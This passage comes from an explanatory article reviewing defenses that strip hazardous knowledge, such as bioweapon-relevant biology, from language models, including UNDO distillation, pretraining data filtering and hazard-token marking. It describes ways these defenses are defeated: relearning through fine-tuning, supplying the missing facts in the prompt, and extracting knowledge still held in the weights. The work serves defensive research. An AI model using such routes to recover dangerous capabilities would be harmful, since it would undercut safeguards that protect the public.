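where $N$ is random noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay as they were, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ they are completely random. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 combined with noise of 0.20 becomes 0.212. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data in the same relearning test. It used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

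Half of the text in the language experiment was Korean, an unusually large and separate body of knowledge to remove. Results were weaker on the WMDP questions with Gemma 2 2B. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they didn't repair the model for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original training.

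### What a model can still work out or look up

A model may be able to infer facts that were left out of its training data. Cloud and colleagues argue that ordinary biology covers much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon, so a filter might have to remove most of biology to be safe. They didn't test this, but Maiwald and colleagues' protein models offer some evidence. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they got larger. Models trained without any viral proteins improved about 36% as much, though their training data still included similar proteins from other organisms.

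Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it is meant to find, but only 44% of its flags are correct. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and useful knowledge share the same words and concepts, and proposes keeping both. Its method puts a special token before hazardous sentences during training so that the model can learn which questions to refuse. The model keeps the useful knowledge, but the dangerous knowledge also stays in the weights, where someone with the model's files might extract it.

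Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and harmful text did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question but very little to be offensive.

As with unlearned models, a user can supply the missing facts to a filtered model in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biosecurity questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the combinations of defenses they tested resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage.
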